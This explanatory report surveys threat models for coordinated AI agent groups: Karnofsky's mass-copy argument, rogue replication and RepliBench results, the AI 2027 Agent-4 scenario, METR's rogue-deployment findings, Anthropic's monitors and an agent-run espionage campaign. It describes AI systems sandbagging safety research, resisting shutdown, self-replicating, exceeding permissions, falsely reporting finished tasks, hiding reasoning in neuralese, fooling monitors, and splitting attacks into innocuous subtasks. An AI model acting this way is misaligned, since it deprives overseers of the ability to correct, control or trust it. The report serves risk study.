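# Threat models for coordinated groups of autonomous AI agents

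## What counts as a collective of AI agents

An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a code editor, to pursue a task over many steps with little human direction. Companies increasingly run agents in groups, and researchers who study catastrophic risks from AI have begun to ask what a group could do that a single agent could not. They present their answers as threat models, which are accounts of who or what could cause a harm, with what aims and abilities, by which steps and under which assumptions. The actor in some threat models is a single, very capable AI system, while in others it is a coordinated group of agents. These groups are called "swarms", "hives" and "multi-agent systems", among other names, and the terms do not all mean the same thing.

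### Models, instances and agents

Most of these agents run on large language models (LLMs), which learn from large amounts of text to interpret and produce language. A model's learning is stored in its weights, a very long list of numbers that developers adjust during training. The weights are a file, so anyone who has them can run many copies of the model at once. Each running copy is an instance, with its own task, memory and share of computing power. Instances with the same weights start with the same dispositions and come to differ because of their instructions, later events and chance. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report by more than forty researchers for the Cooperative AI Foundation, treats this ease of copying as a fundamental fact about AI that lets developers spread the high cost of training one system over millions of instances.

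A model becomes an agent when developers connect it to tools and let it run. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) defines agents as LLMs "autonomously using tools in a loop". On each turn, the model makes a request, such as a web search, the tool returns a result, and the model takes that result into account in its next request. Agency comes in degrees. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) breaks it down into autonomy (how far a system acts without human direction), efficacy (how much it can change its surroundings), goal complexity, and generality, and profiles systems as different as the Go-playing program AlphaGo and a Waymo self-driving car. Its autonomy scale runs from automating a single task to acting outside the control of the principal, the person or organisation for whom the agent was meant to act.

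In many working systems, an agent called the orchestrator hands out parts of a task to other agents, called subagents. In Anthropic's research system, a lead agent reads the user's question, draws up a plan and creates subagents, giving each an objective, a format for its answer and limits on its task. Each subagent has its own context window, which is the text a model can take into account at one time. The subagents search in parallel and return condensed findings, and the lead agent then writes the answer or creates more subagents. This arrangement outperformed a single agent by about 90% on Anthropic's internal test, which partly explains why developers build groups of agents.

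### What a threat model contains

A complete threat model specifies an actor, its aim and abilities, an opportunity to use those abilities, the steps that follow, and the resulting harm. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) gives the power-seeking model as a well-explored example, in which highly capable future AI systems seek and acquire power, then use it to kill or disempower humanity. A critic can dispute each part separately, for instance by accepting that AI systems would have the necessary abilities but denying that they would have an opportunity to use them.

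Bales's own model has no single actor. AI contributes to disinformation, wider access to weapons, inequality and other harms, which worsen one another until they add up to a catastrophe that nobody set out to cause. Attributing a catastrophe to a collective is a stronger claim, because it requires explaining what the group is after and how its members come to act together.

Threat models about the future also rest on assumptions, which an author can either defend or simply state. Bales simply states his and calls the resulting threat model conditional. He assumes that power stays spread among many human institutions, that change remains slow enough for people to follow, and that no AI agent pursues its goal without limit. He then describes what could happen if those assumptions hold. He compares this to how NASA studies the ways a space mission might fail. Engineers look for failures plausible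 enough to deserve attention, without having to show that any of them will occur.

This literature has no single threshold for "catastrophic". Bales means existential catastrophe, which he defines, following the philosopher Toby Ord, as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Human extinction is the clearest case, but an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation or a permanent dictatorship would also qualify. Hammond and colleagues deliberately choose smaller examples, such as a stock market crash or a rise in petrol prices, to illustrate mechanisms. Each threat model therefore needs further argument to show how such mechanisms could lead to a catastrophe in Bales's sense.

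### Three conditions for a collective

CBS News, in *What is an "AI swarm"?* (2026), describes a swarm as a group of AIs that work together toward a shared goal. The goal need not be harmful, and one of the article's examples is a set of hospital agents that fetch patient records and coordinate admissions. This definition captures the ordinary idea but does not specify what "working together" requires.

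*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, 2025) defines the broader term, multi-agent system, more fully as a network of two or more autonomous agents that can make their own decisions, may hold private information, and interact through messages or by changing a shared environment. The agents typically have varying degrees of autonomy, can pursue their own or a principal's objectives, and can adapt to changes around them. The definition covers closed teams built for one task as well as open systems whose members may compete.

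A collective is narrower than an open multi-agent system. It consists of several agents that have separate tasks or memories and adjust their actions to one another in pursuit of a common aim. An open multi-agent system can therefore contain one or more collectives without being one itself. The common aim need not be conscious. Hammond and colleagues follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett in ascribing goals to a system whenever doing so helps to predict its behaviour, which avoids disputes about whether machines have minds.

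Botnets and markets fall outside the definition. A botnet is a network of hijacked computers that carry out an operator's commands. It can knock a website offline by flooding it with traffic, but its machines do not respond to one another, and Hammond and colleagues note that static strategies and the pace of human coordination limit what botnets can do. Buyers and sellers in a market constantly adjust to one another through prices, but each trades for private ends. An agent that runs subagents is harder to classify, as are three other arrangements.

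### Four hard cases

Suppose a thousand customers each run an instance of the same model, and the instances never exchange a message. If the model has a flaw, all thousand may fail in the same way on the same day, which could look planned. Hammond and colleagues point out that a common cause can align the decisions of separate systems just as communication can, and identical weights are such a cause. If the instances do not adjust to one another, they are not a collective. Theirs is a correlated failure, in which many agents fail at once because of one shared source.

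The case is less clear if the copies take into account that they are copies. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose separately whether to cooperate. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A player who faces a near-duplicate may reason that the other will probably make the same choice, and that cooperating is therefore the better option. Douglas Hofstadter called this superrationality. It is consistent with evidential decision theory, which judges an action by what it indicates about the outcome. Copies that reason this way would be adjusting to one another without any contact.

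How well similar agents can coordinate without communicating also depends on small details. Hammond and colleagues ran an experiment with older models in which pairs of driving agents had to clear a path for emergency vehicles. Unspecialised models failed in 2 of 40 simulations. The researchers then trained one model on the American convention of yielding to the right and the other on an Indian convention of yielding to the left. This pair failed in 31 of 40 simulations because their conventions conflicted, even though the agents had the same goal as before.

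With pricing software, it can be unclear whether the agents share an aim. From 2017, many German petrol stations adopted algorithms that set prices from past sales data, the weather and information about competitors. Research reported by Hammond and colleagues found that adoption raised margins by 28% where two stations competed and by 9% across markets with more than one station. They read this as strong evidence that the algorithms had adapted their strategies to collude. Economists call such collusion tacit when the parties do not communicate. The algorithms were separate and responded to one another, but each served the profit of its own station, and high prices happened to suit both. One could still treat a pair of stations as a single price-setter if that predicted their behaviour better, for example if each reliably punished the other's price cuts until the old price returned. Margin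 figures alone cannot show whether it does. Mutual adjustment can also go wrong for everyone involved. In 2011, two simple bots on Amazon, each resetting its price in response to the other, ended up offering a biology textbook for 24 million dollars.

Hammond and colleagues use "collusion" for any unwanted cooperation between AI systems, which includes the petrol stations' algorithms. In a narrower sense, collusion is cooperation among agents against the interests or instructions of the people they work for. The petrol algorithms do not fit the narrower sense, because they worked for the station owners, who profited at drivers' expense.

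Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind Kimi, already has a product, based on its K2.5 model, in which a trained orchestrator directs up to 100 subagents through as many as 1,500 coordinated steps. In one of the company's examples, Kimi creates 100 subagents to search in parallel for the three leading creators in each of 100 specialised YouTube fields. The subagents have separate tasks but share an aim, which the user set. Whether they adjust to one another depends on the design. In Anthropic's system of June 2025, the subagents could not coordinate, and the lead agent could not steer them once they had started and had to wait for each batch to finish. Such a system resembles a single agent more than a collective. It would become a collective if the subagents could exchange findings and change course while working. Developers can bring about that change just by trying to make a system faster.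 Anthropic was already considering a step in that direction, agents that work concurrently and create new subagents as needed, because waiting for the slowest subagent held up the rest.

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents launched in January 2026, has many agents and gives them a way to contact each other. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reports over two million registered agents and states that no human users take part, though other researchers mention a continuing debate about human presence on the platform. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) covers about 185,000 active agents and finds many of the statistical regularities of human online communities. Such regularities are weak evidence of real exchange between agents. For example, *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) notes that the "small-world" pattern, in which short chains of contacts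 link most members, can arise in systems that are not social in any meaningful way.

Studies of agent behavior on Moltbook disagree. *MoltNet* (2026), which follows 148,000 agents for a month, finds that they post more after receiving many upvotes, converge on the norms of particular communities and object when others break them. *Form Without Function* (2026) finds negligible reciprocity, votes that carry little signal and hardly any argument. If *MoltNet* is right, there is some mutual adjustment on the site. Neither study reports an aim that the members share, so the population as a whole is not a collective, though smaller groups might form within it.

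### One actor or many

Some of these difficulties arise because agents can be counted in more than one way. A thousand instances of one model, working for a thousand customers, count as one agent by their weights but a thousand by their memories or their principals. The question hardly arises with people, because each person has one body and one memory. Speaking to CBS News, AI safety researcher David Krueger compared a swarm to a colony of bees, which share a "hivemind" and "may even be better viewed as having one single mind".

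Hammond and colleagues call this possibility emergent agency. A single termite cannot build a mound and does not plausibly have the goal of building one, but an observer can predict the colony's behaviour well by ascribing that goal to it. In February 2025 they knew of no example of collective agency among advanced AI agents, and they called the subject quite speculative. The July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face, in which about 700 OpenAI agents eventually took part, has since given researchers a case to examine.

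Whether a group of agents counts as one actor or many changes almost every part of a threat model. If the group is one actor, the analyst has one aim to explain, and the group's abilities are roughly those of a single agent with more time and the capacity to do more tasks at once. Defenders might end the threat by shutting down the orchestrator. If the group is many actors, the analyst also has to explain how the agents find one another, why they would share an aim, and what happens when some of them drop out. The plan can fail at each of these added steps, which makes the scenario less likely in that respect. It is also harder to stop once under way, because the remaining agents can keep working after one is removed.

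What a safety test must cover also depends on whether a group behaves as one agent. If it does, testing one instance would reveal most of what matters. If it doesn't, testing one instance may miss abilities that exist only in combination. Jones and colleagues (2024), whose experiment Hammond and colleagues describe, paired a capable model that had strict safeguards with a weaker model that had few. Either model alone produced vulnerable computer code in less than 3% of attempts, and the pair did so in 43%. The two models did not form a collective, because a human adversary divided the work between them. The experiment still shows that good results from testing two models separately can be poor evidence about the pair. At the time of their report, Hammond and colleagues knew of no security testing of leading models that went beyond individual systems.

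### Coordination that fails and coordination that succeeds

Hammond and colleagues also offer the most detailed classification of the risks that arise when AI agents interact. They distinguish three failure modes by whether people want the agents to cooperate and how far the agents' objectives overlap. Miscoordination and conflict occur when cooperation is wanted, and collusion occurs when it is not. They also describe seven risk factors, which are conditions under which these failures arise largely regardless of the agents' incentives. The classification excludes dangers that a single system would pose in much the same way, including the difficulty of making one system pursue what its principal wants. Most of the categories can be sorted by whether coordination succeeds or fails, although the classification does not sort them this way.

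| Category | What happens | Coordination |
|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination (failure mode) | Agents with the same objective take actions that do not fit together | Breaks down |
| Conflict (failure mode) | Agents with partly different objectives miss an outcome that would have been better for some and worse for none | Breaks down |
| Collusion (failure mode) | Agents cooperate where people want them to compete or to check one another | Succeeds |
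| Information asymmetries | Some agents know what others do not, which hinders agreement and rewards deception | Mostly breaks down |
| Network effects | Errors spread from agent to agent, or one flaw affects many agents at once | Mostly absent |
| Selection pressures | Training and competition favour traits such as aggression or deceptiveness | Either |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents that adapt to one another produce feedback loops and sudden shifts | Breaks down |
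| Commitment and trust | Agents that cannot make binding promises lose joint gains; agents that can may also make credible threats | Either |
| Emergent agency | The group has abilities or goals that no member has | Mostly succeeds |
| Multi-agent security | Large numbers of agents make new attacks possible and offer new targets | Succeeds, on the attackers' side |

Threat models of collectives draw mainly on research into collusion, emergent agency and group attacks, the last of which is a part of multi-agent security. Schroeder de Witt, who also contributed to the Hammond report, develops multi-agent security into its own research field, the study of threats that arise or grow through interaction among agents. In a swarm attack, as his overview describes it, many agents pool their resources to overwhelm a target, search together for weaknesses, or assemble sensitive information from fragments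 that look harmless individually. A heterogeneous attack combines agents with different abilities or restrictions, as in the experiment by Jones and colleagues. Both undermine the common security assumption that limiting each agent also limits what the group can do. He also lists harmful behaviour that develops among interacting agents without an outside attacker. His evidence for this comes largely from games and simulations.

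Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as agents get better at communicating and at modelling one another, whereas conflict and collusion may get worse as agents become more capable. Miscoordination limits the threat from a collective, because agents that duplicate work, misread instructions or follow incompatible conventions are less able to carry out a shared plan. But developers have strong commercial reasons to fix these faults, so evidence that one generation of agents coordinates badly is a weak argument against threat models that concern later ones.

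A threat model should state who sets the collective's aim, how the agents communicate, how they divide work, and who can stop them. The aim may come from a user, a hostile operator, the developer through training, or nobody in particular. The agents may communicate through direct messages or through changes to something they share, or they may not communicate at all and only have the same weights. An orchestrator can assign the tasks, or the agents can divide them up unaided. *Form Without Function* reports that on Moltbook, hard constraints in the agents' instructions changed behaviour overnight, while softer guidance had little effect. A group that runs on many owners' machines has no such central control, and stopping it may depend on reaching every instance or on the agents' corrigibility, their willingness to be corrected or shut down.

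## Scenarios in which no human directs the agents

In four prominent threat models, people build the agents and usually set them to work, but nobody chooses the aim that makes the group dangerous. One model involves hundreds of millions of AI systems spread through the world economy, while another involves a small set of agents running unnoticed on a company's own servers. The models also differ in how much of the scenario is argued for rather than assumed.

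### Human-level AI in very large numbers

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), a post on his blog Cold Takes, that AI could overpower humanity without being far more capable than any person. He imagines an AI that can do roughly what a person working remotely from a computer can do, and argues that enough copies of it could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone if they set out to do so. Earlier arguments mostly concerned superintelligent systems, which would far exceed any person's abilities.

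His estimate of the number of copies starts from the assumption that training a model takes far more computing power than running it. Once training ends, the developer can use the same amount of computing power to run copies. The estimate is a single division:

copies running for one year = computation used in training ÷ computation one copy uses in a year

Karnofsky adapts his figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra that estimates the computation needed for human-level AI from comparisons with biology, and he assumes that such AI arrives around 2036. In his figures, training takes 10³⁰ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and one copy uses 10¹⁴ per second, so the computation used for training could run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds. A year has about 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds, so the same computation could run roughly 300 million copies for a year. That is more than a thousand times the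 workforce of Google, more than a hundred times the US armed forces with their reserves, and between 5% and 10% of the world's working-age population.

The number of copies depends only on the ratio of training computation to the computation needed to run each copy, and both are uncertain. If training took a tenth as much computation and running each copy took ten times as much, the estimate would be 3 million copies, which is closer to the size of an army than of a civilisation. Karnofsky notes that Cotra's central estimates would instead raise the figure, because he chose his own inputs to fit an early arrival of such AI.

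Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August (Raj, *AI is now building AI*). That is one ten-thousandth of Karnofsky's figure. But Anthropic's figure counts the agents it chose to run on one platform, while Karnofsky's is the number of copies a developer could run if it spent a whole training budget on them. Anthropic's agents are also less capable than those Karnofsky assumes, since the company says its model Claude does not yet work fully autonomously in any measured area of its research. Present use is therefore far from the scenario, but the comparison does not show how quickly the gap could close.

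The 300 million copies can do well-paid work to rent more hardware, and they can research ways to run more copies on the same machines. Both would push the population into the billions. Karnofsky expects people to do much of this willingly because it is profitable, and to give AI systems a part in running companies, robots and weapons. Apart from scattered incidents, the AIs behave well while their numbers grow, much as a discontented population avoids hopeless uprisings. They then secure property and servers that nobody can easily shut down, for example with the help of human allies, and build enough military strength there to overpower everyone else.

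Karnofsky also considers a world in which human-level AI is restricted to a few machines. A single escaped copy there would find plenty of computing power for rent and little competition for it. He describes this situation in the words of the researcher Carl Shulman, "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks".

Karnofsky accepts that people could make things harder for the AIs by switching off servers, but he thinks a large population of AIs would find some way around this, and that a fairly small amount of safe property could house a great many copies. He calls his account of how this might happen speculative, and its strength depends on the examples he gives.

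The argument is weaker on coordination. Karnofsky asks the reader to suppose that "for some weird reason" people consistently build AI systems that coordinate to overthrow humanity. He addresses how they would coordinate in a footnote, which suggests that they could open email accounts and write to one another. But 300 million copies that serve different customers are not a coordinated force, and the systems of rival companies might check each other. Karnofsky calls this last possibility "balance of power" and answers that it would not help if the AIs collectively had different goals from people and were willing to work together. That is true, but it assumes the AIs would be willing to work together, which is what the objection questions.

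His better defence is that very few things could end human civilisation even if they "tried", so anyone about to create one should have to explain why it would be safe. This is a good reason to investigate whether copies would share an aim against people, a question he leaves to later posts, but it gives no estimate of how likely that is. His arithmetic shows what the copies would be capable of, and a further argument about their motives is needed to show that they are a threat.

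### Rogue replication

Karnofsky's copies begin on the computers of the company that trained them. In 2024 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, set out a threat model called rogue replication, in which AI agents outside anyone's control obtain their own computing power and run copies of themselves. In this scenario, a model first spreads beyond its developer's control. The agents then acquire enough money and computing power to sustain themselves, and their population becomes large enough to cause serious harm and so hard to find that nobody can shut it all down.

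*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a scenario that starts with an ordinary business. One or a few of its agents become able to copy themselves, secure computing power and avoid shutdown. The resulting population keeps acting after its task has ended and the business believes it has retired the agents. Others can still trace the agents' actions back to the business. By then the agents are running in an open environment with no central authority, so no party can enforce a shutdown everywhere.

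Such a population grows only if its copies earn more than they cost to run and the surplus pays for new copies faster than defenders remove old ones. Suppose that every ten copies earn enough in a month to set up five more, and that defenders remove three of the ten in the same month. The population then grows by 20% a month, and 100 copies would become about 8,000 in two years. If defenders remove six in ten instead, the population shrinks and eventually dies out. A small change in earnings, running costs or the rate of removal can therefore determine whether the population expands or remains a nuisance.

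These scenarios don't require agents that start with a hostile aim. An agent may copy itself just because copying helps with its task. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) tests this possibility by asking an agent to keep a computer service available while an automated process periodically shuts parts of the service down to reclaim resources. The researchers then check whether the agent replicates itself onto other machines. In an earlier version of the test, the agent could keep the service available by expanding it in place, so the agent had less reason to replicate.

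The agents' aim could also change as their population grows. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that copies that earn more, or better resist interference, will displace the rest, until the population consists of systems suited to surviving and spreading. This argument relies on natural selection, which requires copies to differ from one another and pass on their differences. METR's earlier name for the threat, "autonomous replication and adaptation", covers both requirements. Copies with identical weights do not differ in this way unless the agents alter their own instructions or retrain themselves.

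The copies need not communicate either. If each supported itself and never contacted another, the population would be large but not a collective. A thousand fraudsters working separately do a thousand times the harm of one, but they cannot divide up an attack on a single well-defended target. A threat model in which a large population causes a catastrophe must therefore assume either that the separate harms add up to something very large or that the copies find one another and pool their resources.

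An escaped population would also compete for much of the same money as people running newer models on more hardware, while police and security firms tried to shut it down. In the example above, competition would lower the agents' earnings and policing would raise the rate at which they are removed. But the agents need only a surplus, so they could survive without beating better-funded rivals. Stopping them late would also be difficult. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) points out that there is no single off switch once agents have left the machines on which they started.

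Rogue replication was once central to how AI companies assessed danger. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) compares METR's model with OpenAI's "model autonomy" and DeepMind's "self-proliferation". The three use different concepts, but all count self-replication among the core abilities that would make a system dangerous. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set out the companies' commitments to safeguards, and past versions of both tracked autonomous replication as an ability that required safeguards. METR's main risk assessment of 2026 concerns agents still inside the companies.

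### What tests of replication have found

*RepliBench* (2025), a benchmark from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), tests four abilities that an agent would need to replicate autonomously. The agent would have to get hold of its own weights, run itself on new machines, obtain money or computing power, and keep its access over time. The benchmark has 65 tasks in 20 families, which AISI ran in isolated environments with simulated versions of outside services. One family tests whether an agent can set up a copy of itself that can in turn set up another.

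The design makes failure more informative than success. AISI reasons that a model that cannot do the component tasks probably cannot replicate on its own, and a developer can cite that failure when arguing that the model is safe. A model that passes every component task might still fail to combine them against real defences.

AISI tested seven leading models. The best of them scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on 9 of the 20 in their hardest variants. The scores are "pass@10", which counts a task as solved if at least one of ten attempts succeeds. This standard is generous because, if attempts are independent, a model that succeeds only 7% of the time is more likely than not to pass. Whether such a model is dangerous depends on what happens when an attempt fails. An agent can retry a confusing web form without consequences, but a failed attempt to take a company's model weights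 may alert the company.

Models did well where a service had a clear interface, as with renting computing power or handling cryptocurrency. They had some success persuading simulated people to give them money. They failed completely at the identity checks that banks and other financial firms use, and they struggled with realistic protections around model weights and with keeping a set of agents running for long. AISI expected models to do better on identity checks soon, because better image generators had appeared after the tests.

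In some failures, models reported completing tasks on which they had taken no action, skipped parts that seemed ethically doubtful, or refused to continue after noticing that they were in a simulation. These failures had little to do with ability, so scores on such tests can understate what a model is able to do.

In the institute's next published results, success on self-replication tasks rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years, as Transformer reports in *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. The institute summarizes its findings more cautiously in UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, where it says that several of the necessary abilities were improving, but only in controlled and simplified environments. The newest RepliBench results in that report date from the third quarter of 2025, so they are better read as a lower limit on the abilities of late-2026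 models than as a current estimate.

Other researchers have tested replication as a whole. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* reported in 2025 that AI systems copied themselves completely and behaved in ways that avoided shutdown. In May 2026, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* reported that models could break into computers and replicate there. The second paper distinguishes agents that a person deliberately releases from agents that replicate on their own initiative, and notes that the latter face additional barriers. Showing that a model can copy itself when asked provides little evidence about whether it would do so unasked.

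These results largely refute one objection to METR's 2024 model, that AI systems cannot copy themselves. They provide little evidence about whether agents could fund themselves. No experiment described here shows a population of agents that pays its own costs for months while people try to remove it.

### The Agent-4 collective in *AI 2027*

An escaped population has to find money and hardware, but a group inside an AI company already gets both from the company. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, follows such a group month by month at OpenBrain, a fictional American company. The group consists of copies of a model called Agent-4, which OpenBrain uses to automate its research.

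By September 2027 in the story, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 are running at about 50 times the speed of human thought, so each does about a year's work every week. Together, they do the work of about 15 million people, a twentieth of the workforce in Karnofsky's example. The number of copies is ten times the number of agents Anthropic reported on its internal platform in August 2026.

AI 2027 is more cautious than Karnofsky about how much a large number of AIs can achieve. It estimates that Agent-4's labour speeds up progress in AI algorithms by a factor of only about 50, because experiments take time and the company has a limited number of chips to run them on. An earlier model, Agent-3, runs as 200,000 copies and speeds up progress only fourfold. If research on weapons or robots runs into similar limits, a population of human-level AIs would gain power much more slowly than its size suggests.

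In *AI 2027*, copies of Agent-4 share information in two ways that people cannot easily follow. Current models do much of their reasoning in text, which they write in small units called tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token carries at most about 17 bits of information. Inside the model, each step involves a list of several thousand numbers. *AI 2027* supposes that by 2027 developers let a model feed these lists directly back into itself, which could pass along more than 1,000 times as much information per step. It calls this "neuralese". The model's long-term memory takes the same form, and all the agents that work for one company or on one type of job share some of its memory banks. Agent-3, which monitors Agent-4, cannot read Agent-4's neuralese any better than people can read Agent-3's.

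The copies learn to work together because OpenBrain trains them to. It gives a model a research problem, several hundred chips and a thousand other copies to work with, and rewards the group for impressive results. Honesty counts for only a small part of the training, and outside a narrow range of checkable claims the training process cannot distinguish an honest answer from one that only looks honest. Agent-4 ends up with a mixture of drives, which AI 2027 summarises as continuing AI research, growing in knowledge and influence, and avoiding shutdown.

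The last of these belongs to the group rather than its members. Individual copies do not resist being turned off, since that happens constantly in ordinary work, but the collective and its medium-sized divisions do act to preserve themselves. The authors compare this with human organisations, which seek to survive because survival helps with everything else they do, and because organisations that neglect it tend to lose out. A safety test that threatened one copy with shutdown could therefore miss this behaviour.

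Agent-4 does not need to escape. It does most of its assigned work well, so the company gives it more responsibility, including for the company's cybersecurity and the design of the next model, Agent-5. It deliberately underperforms on the small part of safety research that might expose it, and it plans to make Agent-5 serve the Agent-4 collective instead of following the company's rules. Researchers then notice that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their results on some safety tasks, as if the noise had disrupted an effort to do badly. Probes of the model's internal activity also suggest that it is often processing ideas about deception and takeover. The evidence is not conclusive, and a rival Chinese project is two months behind.

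AI 2027 then splits into two branches. In the branch where the race continues, a committee votes 6 to 4 to keep using Agent-4. Agent-5 follows, with 400,000 copies that share one memory bank and work almost as a single mind. It gains influence by giving good advice and being good at ordinary politics. AI 2027 says that by the end of 2027, people in this branch have probably lost their last plausible chance to control their future. In the other branch, the company shuts Agent-4 down.

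The scenario acknowledges a serious weakness. If the first AI systems to automate AI research still reason in readable and mostly faithful English, their misalignment would be much easier to notice, and the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic". The evidence from early 2026 favours this possibility. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the most capable model at each of the four companies it examined could not carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down.

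*AI 2027* replies that other developments could have the same effect as neuralese. Models might learn to reason in an efficient artificial language, or developers might train them to write reasoning that looks good, which would teach them to pass messages that monitors take to be harmless. METR reports that the companies said they had not deliberately trained their models' reasoning to look legible. Whether monitors can understand models' reasoning depends on choices that developers can still make. In the scenario, developers face commercial pressure to adopt neuralese because it might make models more capable.

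The scenario also depends on how human institutions behave. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a follow-up from AI Futures Project, places two competitors only a month behind OpenBrain, which the authors thought was closer to the state of the industry at the start of 2026. It also drops the assumption that the company shuts Agent-4 down after finding it misaligned. Within months of publication, the authors moved their median forecast for the automation of coding a year and a half later. Such a delay doesn't change the mechanism, but it allows more time to find out whether models' reasoning stays readable.

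### A rogue deployment inside an AI company

Agents might work on a company's systems without its permission or supervision. The post *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* introduced the term "rogue deployment" for this and proposes sorting AI catastrophes by whether they involve one. The AI itself, an insider, outside hackers or several of these together could start such a deployment. OpenBrain knows that Agent-4 is running and wants it to run, so for most of its story the Agent-4 collective is not a rogue deployment, and a search for unauthorised agents would not find it.

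METR's first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, assesses the threat of a rogue deployment, in which a group of agents of no fixed size obtains some of an AI company's computing power and runs on it autonomously without human knowledge. For the report, METR obtained access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and private information about how the companies used them. It concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, but could not have hidden one of significant scale from an active investigation or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down.

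The agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, mainly where progress is easy to check, as with finding security flaws or rebuilding an existing program. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent. METR's conclusion closely matches this difference, since starting a small deployment takes mostly technical skill, while keeping it running when people are searching for it takes the skills they were weaker at.

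METR describes agents with a modest motive, which is to finish a task or appear to finish it. When tasks were hard, agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to do this, sometimes egregiously. Extra computing power can help with almost any hard task, so agents have a reason to take some. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* attributes the behavior to training that rewards models for solving problems by whatever means they can find, or more exactly for convincing people that they have. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

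On opportunity, METR found that the companies' monitoring systems caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but that their quality varied and an agent could disable or fool some of them. One METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model, and got past the existing monitors with modest effort. The monitors could not read the researcher's notes and brainstorming, and METR judged that they would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they could. Current models have to write out their reasoning on hard tasks, where monitors can read it, so METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to get past them. This safeguard depends on the reasoning staying readable, and *AI 2027* imagines a scenario in which it does not.

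All of this could be true without leading to catastrophe. A few agents that take extra computing power to finish a task are a security problem, but the company can remove them once it investigates, and agents with no aim beyond the task have no reason to continue after it ends. This is close to METR's view of the models of early 2026. But METR also expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months, and the attack on Hugging Face came about two months after that forecast. The company also can't begin an investigation until somebody notices something, and METR's reassurance assumes that it is already investigating.

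An automated monitor checks every action by agents on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, usually seconds before it takes effect. In August 2026, it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or over 20,000, as Raj reports. A second system reviews activity afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated checks, and about 50 of the most urgent cases reach a human. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic intends the monitoring partly to catch behaviour that develops gradually across several agents. The published counts do not show how well it does this, because they cover single decisions and single transcripts, and each step of a joint effort might look unremarkable by itself.

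The less harmful scenarios require less demanding assumptions. Karnofsky's scenario ends in the defeat of humanity and requires coordination on a scale for which he offers no evidence. METR's report describes an event that requires only a few agents with a hard task and that a company could probably contain.

| | Human-level AI in large numbers (2022) | Rogue replication (2024) | Agent-4 (2025) | Rogue deployment (2026) |
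|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the group | About 300 million copies at first, later billions | Whatever its earnings can support | 300,000 copies at about 50 times human speed | Not fixed; "minimal" in METR's finding |
| Where it runs | Throughout the economy, then on property safe from shutdown | On computers outside any developer's control | On the developer's computers, with permission | On the developer's computers, without permission |
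| Aim | Supposed: to overthrow humanity | Any aim that copying serves; selection may favour survival | Research, influence and survival of the group, learned in training | To complete hard tasks or appear to |
| Communication | Supposed; email would do | Not needed for growth, needed for joint action | Shared memory and neuralese | Not specified |
| Human control | People act too late to switch the AIs off | No one party can shut down every copy | The company could shut it down but hesitates | The company can find and stop it if it investigates |
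| Main doubt | Why would the copies act together? | Can the copies pay their way while people remove them? | Will models' reasoning stop being readable? | Would it last long enough to do great harm? |

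## Scenarios in which people direct the agents, or the group forms unplanned

Karnofsky's scenario leaves open why 300 million copies would act together. When a person directs the agents, that person gives them their common aim. The agents then need not be misaligned, and obedient agents are more useful to an attacker than rebellious ones. The threat depends on who can get hold of capable agents, how much human labour the agents replace, and whether the operator can still stop them. Labour matters because large crimes have usually needed many willing people, any of whom might refuse or inform on the others. Research on AI-assisted coups is motivated by the same concern.

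### An espionage campaign run mostly by agents

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying operation that used its coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company labelled GTG-1002, and confirms a handful of successful break-ins.

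The operators had built a framework in which Claude, as the orchestrator, split each attack into small technical tasks and handed them to subagents. The subagents did not know the purpose of their work, and each task looked legitimate in isolation, so a check on any one subagent could easily miss the attack. The operators also lied to Claude about who they were. Nothing in the case suggests that the agents themselves wanted to spy. The subagents seem to have reported to the orchestrator rather than to one another, so, like Anthropic's research system, they were not quite a collective.

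Anthropic estimates that agents did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, based on the pace, volume and pattern of their requests. At the busiest times, the agents carried out several operations per second. In one sequence, they spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing their findings and approving the break-in. The estimate measures only labour, and people still made the critical decisions. They also chose the targets, allowed the use of stolen passwords and decided which data to take.

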